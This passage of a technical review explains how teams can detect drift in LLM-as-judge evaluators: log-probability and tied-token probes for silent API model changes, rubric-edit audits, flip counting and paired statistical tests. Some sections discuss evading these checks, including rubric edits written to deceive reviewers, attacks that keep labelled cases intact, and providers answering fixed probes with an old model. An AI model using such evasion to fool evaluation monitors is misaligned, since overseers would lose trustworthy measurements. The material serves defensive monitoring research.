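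Chauvin and colleagues look for such changes with a prompt of one letter. Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the five to twenty largest. The tracker sends "x" every hour, requests one token and stores these log-probabilities. They fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. The tracker therefore compares the averages of two adjacent windows of 24 responses:

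$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

n is the number of distinct tokens that appear in either window, and the two barred terms are the mean log-probabilities of token i in each window. If a token is missing from a response's list, the tracker uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

The tracker computes the running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 values. It reports a change when S is at least 12 standard deviations above that mean and above 1.0. At 1.0, a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so small changes won't trigger an alarm.

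Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at one of 10 providers, for more than four months. The tracker flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be stable. It flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The true number of changes is unknown. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

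At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly tracking costs $0.14 per endpoint per year. An alternative based on algebra questions would cost $332, and one that compares longer outputs would cost $146. Chauvin and colleagues tested the methods in the laboratory on 290 altered versions of five open models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, adding noise or removing weights. The cheapest method was also the most sensitive. S was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% and 67.0% for the alternatives' own measures. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. The field alarm was much stricter than the laboratory test, so the 37 reports probably leave out many small changes.

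The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method, B3IT, that needs only the output text. It uses inputs for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. If d is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks, the leading token's share of the two is

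$$p = \sigma(d/T)$$

with σ the same function as in the DPO loss. Suppose T is 0.01 and a little fine-tuning shifts the gap by 0.05. On a tied input, p jumps from 0.5 to 0.993, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now nearly always gives one. If the gap was 1 to begin with, p is practically 1 before and after, and the output shows nothing. The researchers prove a general version. As the temperature approaches zero, the test's signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any change to the model if at least two tokens tie for first place, and falls to zero if one token leads.

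Rounding and fluctuations between requests make exact ties common enough to find, though they ought to be rare. B3IT tries very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then periodically samples each one three times. It needs several prompts because three samples of an evenly tied input will all agree by chance a quarter of the time.

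The researchers searched 131 endpoints for these inputs and found at least one on 73% to 78%, depending on how much they spent. In an earlier trial they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters.

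Hourly monitoring of those endpoints would cost about $0.52 each per year, or $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices, which is still far less than the older text-only methods cost. A change can break the ties that B3IT depends on and force a new search. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints. B3IT also needs the first token of output, which some services hide when the model reasons before it answers.

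### What these tests miss

Neither test would have detected the drift that Ding and colleagues produced, because a rubric edit doesn't change the model and a probe like "x" doesn't include the rubric. The tests would also miss changes to the parser, the voting rule or the incoming cases. A team has to rely on its records to detect changes to its own rubric and code.

The tests can also miss a change that affects only some requests. The second paper by Chauvin and colleagues cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. If 16% of the responses in a window came from a faulty configuration, the log-probabilities of those responses would have to differ from normal by more than 6 on average to push S above 1.0. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses deliberate cases, in which a provider quietly sends a fraction of requests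 to a cheaper model. Honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, but these mostly affect every response, so *API-TAIL* corrects for that shift and then counts the responses that remain improbable for the advertised model. It detected low rates of substitution in mixtures the researchers constructed.

A provider could defeat a fixed probe by recognising it and always answering it with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues discuss this possibility for log-probability tracking but do not test it.

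Drift monitoring can give false reassurance or raise needless alarms. At one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the model splits text. Larger changes may also matter little. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax-M2 model as judges and found that accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points between consecutive releases, although individual verdicts may still have flipped in both directions. A team can therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run the judge on its stored cases again, and use the new verdicts to determine whether the change matters.

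### Why reading an edit is not enough

A team usually knows when its rubric has changed, but deciding whether to accept the edit is harder. The model reviewer in Ding and colleagues' experiments preferred the drifted rubrics, which suggests that good writing is poor evidence that a rubric is sound. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found similar problems with edits that nobody intended to be harmful.

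In the main task, an agent inspects an invented cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. A judge then applies a rubric of yes/no checks, and the report passes only if every answer is yes. The researchers planted the weaknesses and the errors, so they knew which reports should pass. They asked Claude models to review the checks for ambiguity and gaps four times in a row. The original hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus revised it, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

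Most of the damaging additions required the report to recommend a fix, which the task had never asked for. A reviewer could easily approve such a line, since good security reports often recommend fixes. The damage also accumulates across checks that each look nearly harmless. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

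Revision could also make a rubric too lenient. Another rubric, which a model had improved using human-style labels, included a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this check in nearly every environment, and one change note called it "the vague completeness check". Before revision, the rubric caught all 12 reports that omitted a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. After four rounds of revision, it caught three in one run and one in the other. Many reviewers would approve deleting a vague check, so they need to see which verdicts depended on it.

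### The four axes of PReMISE

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit a rubric through the judge that applies it. They measure four properties:

- **Structural adequacy.** Three models vote on whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, relies only on what the judge can see, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** Different judges score the same responses, one judge repeats its scoring, and a judge scores under paraphrases of the rubric. Stable results count in the rubric's favour.
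- **Preference fit.** The judge uses the rubric to predict human preferences on pairs that played no part in writing it. The audit also measures how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how far they duplicate one another.
- **Adversarial robustness.** For each criterion, one model writes responses that should score highly while violating the criterion's intent. If the judge gives at least 7 out of 10 and a separate verifier confirms the violation, the attack has succeeded.

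None of the rubric sources that Roy and colleagues compared was best on all four. Their results also show why agreement among judges is a weak test. Rubrics from the Inverse CAI method had some of the highest inter-judge agreement (0.558, where 1 is perfect), yet 51.7% of attacks on them succeeded. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, 0.319, but only 29.7% of attacks succeeded.

The framework also restricts revisions, accepting a new criterion only if fewer attacks succeed and reliability doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance. Revisions under this rule lowered the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges fell from 0.531 to 0.519. The rule doesn't require preference fit to stay the same or improve, so it could allow an edit that made the judge harder to fool but worse at predicting what people prefer. In this case, preference fit barely changed, from 65.0%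 to 64.9%.

An audit takes far more work than reading the rubric. With 500 attacks per criterion, a rubric of twenty criteria needs 10,000 attacks and at least 20,000 model calls. The verifier also makes mistakes. A majority of three human annotators agreed with 72.7% of the violations it reported.

Nobody has run the audit on the rubrics from Ding and colleagues' experiments, but they might pass all four parts. The rubrics were clearly organised, and their effect carried over to other judges, so agreement among judges need not have fallen. Preference fit would reveal the loss only if the audit used labelled pairs from the target domain. The attacks might expose a rubric that rewards overly short answers, but the verifier infers a criterion's intent from its edited text, so if the edit makes brevity the intent, a short answer no longer violates it.

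### Tracing verdicts to single criteria

Asgari and colleagues measure how much each check contributes to a rubric's verdicts. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a result among the players who produced it, in this case the checks. To calculate it, they add the checks one at a time, record which one changes the verdict, and average over all possible orders.

Their players are the checks, and the result is that a report fails. The first check to fail the report settles its fate, and each check that fails it is equally likely to come first. If F is the set of checks that the judge answered with no, each check j therefore receives

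$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a flawed report this share is credit for catching the flaw, and on a correct report it is blame for a false failure. If only one check failed a flawed report, that check has a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report pass. Asgari and colleagues give an example with four checks:

| Report | True label | Checks that failed it | Shares |
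|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | flawed | A | A: 1 credit, unique catch |
| R2 | flawed | A, B | A and B: ½ credit each |
| R3 | flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: ⅓ credit each |
| R4 | correct | D | D: 1 blame |
| R5 | correct | none | none |

Deleting A would let the flawed R1 pass. Deleting D would stop the false failure of R4, and B and C would still fail R3. If B and C were both deleted, only D would fail R3, even though each looks dispensable on its own, so a team has to recompute the shares after each accepted edit.

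The calculation needs one pass/fail label per report and the judge's answer to every check. A team that has saved those answers doesn't need to call the judge again. The shares showed what went wrong in the revisions described above. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame.

Asgari and colleagues then tested four gates, which are rules that decide which changes to accept. They applied the gates to ten sequences of revisions, using 36 labelled reports from four environments, and measured the results on eight other environments. The attribution rules used labels from each report's own environment but excluded the report itself.

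| Gate | What it allows | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision, if results on the labelled reports hold up | Accepted a revision that cut correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Provenance freeze | No deletion or rewriting of checks that came from people or labels; no new check that fails over half of all reports | Admitted checks that fail fewer reports, which cut correct reports passed to 83.3% |
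| Attribution | No loss of a unique catch and no new blame | Allowed the deletion of the completeness check, so that only 25% to 50% of unanticipated omissions were still caught |
| Attribution and freeze | Only changes that satisfy both rules | Correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3% in one sequence |

The combined gate kept nine of the ten sequences within five points of their starting quality. On human-labelled data, it preserved a rubric for checking whether answers were faithful to their sources, but recovered only about half of what a rubric for summaries had lost. The samples were small, and all the judges and revisers were Claude models.

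The regression test's failure matters most here. The revision changed no verdicts on the labelled reports, but elsewhere it caused six more of 24 correct reports to fail. This resembles RIPD, although the model that made the revision was trying to improve the rubric. Stricter rubrics in this experiment also tended to catch more flawed reports, so overall agreement may have fallen by less than the six failures suggest. Even so, this honest edit is more worrying than those in Ding and colleagues' control, which caused only small losses.

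This kind of attribution suits checklists in which every check must pass. Ding and colleagues' judge read a page of prose and chose between two responses, so its choice can't be attributed to separate answers. Attribution is easier with a judge that adds up weighted scores, because the margin between two responses is the sum of the weighted differences on each criterion. A team can read each criterion's contribution directly from its logs.

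### Whether the judge applies the criterion

All of these reviews depend on the judge following the criterion. The reversal experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* casts doubt on this. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. When the criterion was reversed, only 16.8% of its verdicts on Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those on LLaMA's flipped. When a verdict stayed the same, the judge had usually found both the criterion and its opposite violated, which happened in 82.4% of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA.

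A judge that habitually answers no would produce this pattern, but a careful judge might too, because a response that never mentions vaccination satisfies neither "recommends vaccination" nor "advises against vaccination". The flip rates therefore understate how well the judge follows its criteria, by an unknown amount.

A companion experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge correctly told the responses apart in 37.7% of 493 such pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them by hand.

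Asgari and colleagues' judges were much newer models, and they followed the rubric closely. On the same reports, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the set of checks, while three Claude judges usually agreed within a few points. More capable judges probably respond more to a rubric edit, whether it is a correction or a mistake. A team can test its judge without labels by reversing a criterion and counting how many verdicts change. If hardly any do, further work on the wording is unlikely to help.

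### Edits made to deceive

None of the three review methods has been tested on a rubric edit written to deceive. In Roy and colleagues' work, attackers wrote deceptive responses but did not change the rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested model-written revisions that were meant to help, and they distinguish these from the drift that Ding and colleagues studied. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used criteria that were openly reversed.

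The regression test would probably miss such an edit, since Ding and colleagues chose rubrics that maintained agreement on labelled cases. The attribution gate also uses labelled cases, so an attacker who knew them could preserve every unique catch and do the damage on other cases. The provenance freeze looks stronger, because Ding and colleagues' attacks rewrote an entire human-written rubric, which the freeze forbids. But the freeze restricts only automated revision, so an engineer with permission to edit the human-written text could still make the change. The team would then depend on its record of who wrote and approved that change.

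## Comparing old and new verdicts without human labels

A rubric edit that looks harmless to every reviewer can still lower agreement, but only by changing verdicts. A team that kept the old evaluator can therefore run both versions on the same target cases and see which verdicts change. This requires no human labels, and it also works when the judge model or parser changes.

### Counting flips

The team draws a random sample of recent target cases, each a question with two responses, and runs both the old and the new evaluator on every case. A sample of 1,000 cases requires 2,000 judgments, plus some repeats to measure noise. Both runs must show the responses in the same order. When Yang and colleagues swapped the responses on LLMBar, MiniMax judges changed 11.7% to 14.7% of their verdicts and Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%, so an accidental change of order could flip more verdicts than a rubric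 edit. If an evaluator can also return a tie or an unreadable answer, the team should count a move into or out of those categories as a flip too, because the limit below doesn't hold otherwise.

Suppose that, out of n cases, R flips repair an error and E flips create one. The change in agreement ΔA and the flip rate F are

$$\Delta A = \frac{R - E}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{R + E}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\Delta A| \le F$$

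Repairs and new errors cancel in the first expression and add up in the second, so agreement can't rise or fall by more than the flip rate. This is true for any reference labels, even ones nobody has collected.

In the worst case Ding and colleagues found, correct target verdicts fell from 826 to 547 per 1,000. A team that ran both rubrics on those cases would have seen at least 279 verdicts per 1,000 reverse, without labelling any of them.

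The rise from 686 to 706 correct benchmark verdicts could involve as few as 20 flips or as many as 608. The maximum would occur if the two evaluators never erred on the same case. A team already has both sets of verdicts after the usual check, so it can count the flips without collecting more. The count might give a warning in a case like Ding and colleagues' training experiment, where policies trained on benchmark pairs got worse although agreement had risen.

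A low flip count is more reassuring than unchanged benchmark agreement because it limits how much agreement on the target domain can have changed. If 300 random target cases produce no flips, the true flip rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one flip in 300 cases about 95% of the time. In that case, agreement can't have changed by more than about one percentage point. But this limit applies only to the kinds of case in the sample. An edit that affects medical questions will cause few flips in a sample with few medical questions.

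The two responses must also differ in whatever the edit affects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the differences within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences. It compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses to a question and was told to make them diverse, so they differed more in content. A drift towards refusals would flip many verdicts on pairs like PRISM's and few on pairs like Community Alignment's.

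Judges also flip some of their own verdicts when they see the same prompt twice. To measure this, the team runs each evaluator a second time. Let p be the probability that the old evaluator picks the first response on a given case, and p′ the probability for the new one. If the runs are independent, then on average

$$F_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\text{old,old}} + F_{\text{new,new}}\right) = \text{mean of } (p' - p)^2$$

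The left side is the flip rate between the evaluators minus the average rate at which each one flips against itself. If it is zero, the two evaluators behave identically on the sample. Because the right side contains squares, a small value still allows a larger change in agreement. If the evaluators differ on 16% of cases and each differs from itself on 15%, the left side is 0.01, and agreement can have changed by at most its square root, which is 10 percentage points.

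### Why flips don't show harm

Suppose the old and new evaluators give the same verdict on 80 of 100 target cases, and people agree with 60 of those shared verdicts. On the other 20 cases the evaluators disagree. Nobody has asked people about any of these cases, so both of the following are possible:

| | Old evaluator correct | New evaluator correct |
|---|---|---|
| People side with the old evaluator on all 20 flips | 80 | 60 |
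| People side with the new evaluator on all 20 flips | 60 | 80 |

In the first row the edit did serious harm, and in the second it was a large improvement. The questions, responses and verdicts are identical in both. Any calculation that uses only this material must give the same answer for both rows, so it will be wrong in one of them. If h is the share of flips on which people side with the old evaluator, then

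$$\Delta A = F\,(1 - 2h)$$

The verdicts supply F, but they contain no information about h.

In the bread example, whether the flip to "Dead yeast." is an error depends on how strictly the person meant "Short answer please." An investigator who reads both answers and forms an opinion has supplied a human label. If the investigator asks another LLM judge instead, they need to know how well that judge matches people on these cases.

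### Estimating accuracy without labels

Statistical methods can estimate a judge's accuracy on unlabelled cases, but each replaces the missing labels with an assumption. One gives more weight to benchmark cases that resemble the target cases, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on similar cases in both domains. That assumption may fail for Ding and colleagues' helpfulness pairs, where an AI labelled the benchmark and people labelled the target. Another averages the judge's confidence. This works if the judge is right on, say, 80% of the target cases where it reports 80% confidence, but an edit that makes a judge wrong may leave it just as confident.

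A third method uses three judges and no labels at all. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies, and let a₁₂ be the share of cases on which judges 1 and 2 agree. If the judges err independently, and if each is equally accurate whichever response is better, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Three equations are enough to find three accuracies:

$$2p_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

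The positive root applies if the judges do better than chance. For example, if every pair agrees on 68% of cases, each judge must be right 80% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Three judges could each be right on 55% of cases but make mostly the same mistakes, so that any two of them agree on 90%. The formula would then put their accuracy at about 95%. A rubric edit that caused all three to make the same new mistakes could raise the estimate while accuracy fell. The problem remains if two of the three judges are the old and new evaluators, because after a rubric edit they share the same judge model and much of its bias.

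### Disagreement between judges

Those imaginary judges have an error correlation of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation for real judges by sampling the same model several times on each case and comparing the errors. On LLMBar, they found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

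Their formula for the accuracy of a majority vote takes this correlation, ρ, into account. It assumes that every case has its own probability q that a juror gets it right, and that q varies across cases according to a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here p is the accuracy of a single juror. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and nearly every q is close to 0 or 1, so the jurors all get a case right or all get it wrong. The jury's accuracy is the probability that more than half of its K votes are correct, averaged over q. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a jury of three independent jurors would be right 89.6% of the time. Its accuracy drops to 80.5% when ρ is 0.7 and to 80.0% when ρ is 0.95, so the two extra votes add almost nothing.

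On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence missed the observed jury accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, and the corrected predictions missed by 0.8. On PandaLM, another set of labelled pairs, the errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes they then predicted, so the close fit shows that the formula describes these juries well but doesn't test it on new ones.

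The same model shows how little disagreement reveals about accuracy. Two jurors disagree on a share of cases equal to

$$D = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% while ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors, stays at 0.95. Disagreement rises from 1.6% to 2.4% of cases, which a team could easily overlook. With ρ at 0.7, it rises from 9.6% to 14.4%, which is easier to see. But an edit can also raise ρ, and then disagreement may fall even as the verdicts get worse. Measuring ρ requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, so a team without labels can't tell whether low disagreement means that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

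These correlations come from repeated samples of one model, and different models probably make more varied errors. But Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models sharing a prompt still did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A vote of three judges also recovered little of the agreement lost under Ding and colleagues' edited rubrics.

A second judge is more useful when it stays fixed and only the first one changes. If a provider replaces the model behind the main judge, a judge from another company will probably disagree with it more often than before. To detect the increase, the team needs to know the usual rate of disagreement. It also needs to keep the second judge on the old rubric, because giving both judges a new one can shift their verdicts together.

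### Finding what the flips favour

Flips can show how a judge has changed, though not whether the change was harmful. If most flips move the judge's preference from full answers to short ones, the people responsible for the rubric can say whether they intended that. A team can start by checking traits that are easy to measure, such as length, refusals, hedging and a casual tone.

The team should compare the rates at which old verdicts for longer and shorter responses flipped, because the number of flips in each direction can mislead. Suppose the old evaluator picked the longer response in 700 of 1,000 cases, and the new one reverses a random fifth of all verdicts. Then 140 verdicts flip to the shorter response and 60 to the longer one. The new evaluator is only noisier, but these counts make it look as if it strongly favours brevity. The rates are equal, since a fifth of each kind of verdict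 flipped. A real shift towards brevity would make verdicts for the longer response flip at a higher rate than those for the shorter one.

To separate traits that occur together, a team can use the regression that Movva and colleagues apply to human preferences:

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z measures how much more of the trait the first response has, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function from the DPO loss. The team fits the regression once to the old verdicts and once to the new ones, then compares the two values of β. Including length prevents a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for headings or examples. But if the judge has drifted towards brevity, the change in length preference is what the team needs to detect, so it should also fit the regression without length.

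Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a toolkit with a ready-made list of traits, including verbosity, confidence and refusal. For each trait and pair, an LLM annotator picks the response that shows more of it, or reports no difference. The toolkit then compares these picks with the preference labels:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs with a clear pick. The agreement measure κ is 0 when the picks match the labels only as often as chance would, and 1 when they always match. Because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, κ equals twice the share of matches minus one. A trait's strength is its relevance times κ. If a trait differs in 40% of pairs and the preferred response has more of it in 70% of those, its relevance is 0.4, its κ is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and its strength is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

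On data from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, and refusing to answer −0.05. Findeis and colleagues also compared four human annotators with GPT-4-Turbo. The strength of verbosity was between 0.30 and 0.37 for the humans and 0.38 for the model. The strength of formal language was between 0.10 and 0.13 for the humans and 0.17 for the model.

A drift investigator can make the same comparison between an old and a new evaluator. Both can use the same trait annotations, because the responses haven't changed. An edit that flipped 5% of all verdicts to favor the response that refuses would raise the strength of refusal by about 0.10. The 95% intervals in these results are only about ±0.02, so the change would be clear with a similar amount of data.

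A list like this would cover the short answers and disengagement that Ding and colleagues' edited rubrics favoured, but other edits may favour something that nobody thought to list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the traits. The model reads each pair with its label and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program ranks them by how many more labels they predict correctly than incorrectly.

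By default, the method discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. A rubric edit that affects only one kind of question could easily fall below that threshold. A team can avoid this by giving the method only the flips, labelled with the new evaluator's choices, because a principle that applies to 5% of all pairs may apply to most of the flips. Noise can still mislead the team, since random reversals of an old preference also look like a principle.

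Movva and colleagues start from the text instead of a model's suggestions. They convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses each difference using a few features, typically about four, from a fixed set of 32 for each dataset. A language model writes a description of each feature from five example pairs, and another model checks the description against 300 further pairs.

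On data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. The researchers also compared the top ten features for each of five datasets with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. They found a statistically significant relation to the labels for 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI did not identify the preference against refusals on LMArena. Its principles were broader, though, and when the researchers put both lists into one regression, each explained some choices that the other didn't.

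If an edit made a judge more tolerant of factual errors, this method's features would probably not reveal it. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, also use a sparse autoencoder, but they apply it inside a reward model trained on about 102,000 preference pairs. They add up the activity of each of 16,384 features over all the chosen responses, h⁺, and over all the rejected ones, h⁻. The feature's score is

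$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A team could compute the scores once with the old labels and once with the new ones, since a flip simply moves a response from one total to the other. But the method requires access to the reward model's internal activity, and it takes much more work than an annotator with a list of traits.

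### Testing the tools on known preferences

A description that sounds plausible may still be wrong, so it helps to test a tool on labels whose cause is known. For Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues made three small datasets by planting preferences. Each had 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the pairs with and without the principles that the method had recovered:

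| Planted preferences | Labels matched without principles | Labels matched with recovered principles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Usual: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| Reversed: false, useless and impolite answers | 0% | 84.4% |

The recovered principles often closely matched the planted ones. Without the steps that test and filter the principles, the share of matched labels fell to 51.7%, 69.4% and 31.1%, so a model's first guesses at an explanation are not reliable.

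This test was easy in some respects. The researchers wrote each pair to express one of the principles and scored the principles on the same 30 pairs that had produced them. The result for the usual preferences is also hard to interpret, because the judge matched every label without help. Drift towards something that models already favour could present the same difficulty.

In a harder test, the researchers reversed human labels from AlpacaEval, a set of general questions. They recovered principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66.4% of the reversed labels with the principles and 26.9% without them. Reversing all of its usual verdicts would have matched 72.3%, so the principles conveyed the general direction of the change but lost some of the detail.

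Drift from a rubric edit would usually be subtler, since it changes only some verdicts. A team can build its own test by adding a known preference to a rubric, such as a preference for answers without hedging, and checking whether the tool identifies it from the verdicts that flipped. A run of Inverse Constitutional AI on 30 pairs cost about five cents with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though a larger sample and a newer model would cost more.

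Movva and colleagues tested their features against the reasons annotators gave in writing for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the annotator's reason matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. They also used the refusal feature to find up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had preferred an unsafe answer, and reversed those labels. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of a set of safety questions right, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Shi and colleagues did the opposite. They reversed the labels of the pairs their features ranked as safest, and safety fell substantially while chat performance barely changed. Both results suggest that the features can identify which labels affect a particular behaviour in training.

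None of this shows that a judge chose a response *because* of the trait. Findeis and colleagues warn that several sets of principles can explain the same labels equally well, and that finding no harmful principle doesn't mean there is none. Labels may also pass on traits that aren't visible in the responses.

With an LLM judge, a team can test a suspected cause directly by adding harmless padding to one response, leaving its content unchanged, and rerunning both evaluators. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLMBar and measured a bias towards padded responses of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. If the old and new evaluators react differently to the same padding, the change has affected how they treat length. Testing for refusals or hedging requires rewriting the response, which makes it harder to change only one thing.

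### If nobody kept the old evaluator

A team that no longer has the old evaluator can't find out how it would have judged a new case. If the team logged the earlier pairs and verdicts, it can run the new evaluator on those pairs and count the verdicts that changed. The limit on the change in agreement still holds for the logged pairs, but they may not include the kinds of questions that users ask now. The team also can't rerun the old evaluator to measure its noise or test it on a padded response.

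The team could train a substitute on the old labels, but the substitute would make its own mistakes. The best small reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Community Alignment correctly predicted 68.6% of the labels it hadn't seen. A substitute that accurate would differ from the old evaluator on about 31% of cases, so comparing it with the new evaluator would show many flips even if nothing had changed. An LLM judge's labels may be easier to predict than people's, and the team can check this by holding back some of the old labels from training.

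Without the earlier pairs of responses, a team may have only summary figures, such as how often the longer response won each month. If that share falls from 70% to 60%, the judge may have started to give more weight to brevity, or the longer responses may have become worse, and the team can't tell which from the figures alone.

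## Choosing and sizing a set of human-labelled cases

Counting flips shows that an evaluator's verdicts have changed, but not whether they have got worse. To tell corrected verdicts from new errors, a team needs people to judge which response is better in some of the target cases.

Collecting more verdicts from LLM judges can't replace human labels. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined how many votes it takes to establish which of two AI systems people prefer. For the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 100 human votes or fewer were always enough. For two of the five judges, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of those pairs. But the other three, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, failed to recover the human preference on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively at any sample size tested. On those pairs, they either favoured the other system or were too evenly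 split, and a larger sample doesn't correct a judge's preference for the wrong system.

### The paired test

Suppose the old and new evaluators have judged the same cases, and people have labelled the flips. Let E be the number of new errors and R the number of repairs. If the edit made no difference to agreement overall, each flip is as likely to be one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

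$$z = \frac{E - R}{\sqrt{E + R}}$$

A z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If 25 of 34 flips are new errors and 9 are repairs, z is 2.74. If new errors and repairs were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

The formula doesn't use cases on which the two evaluators agree, so a team that can run both evaluators can find the disagreements first and pay for labels only on those. Labels on the remaining cases would be useful for measuring how often both evaluators are right or wrong together, but they wouldn't improve the estimate of the change.

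With few flips, the normal approximation behind z is rough, and the usual advice is to calculate exact coin-toss probabilities instead. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this exact test is too strict, so it misses real changes. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 2% in samples of up to 100 pairs, when it should have been close to 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. The choice can matter in a small audit. If nine of eleven flips are new errors, the exact test gives p = 0.065 and the mid-p test gives 0.039.

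### How many cases

Let d be the fall in agreement that a team wants to detect and F the flip rate. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{F} + 0.84\sqrt{F - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

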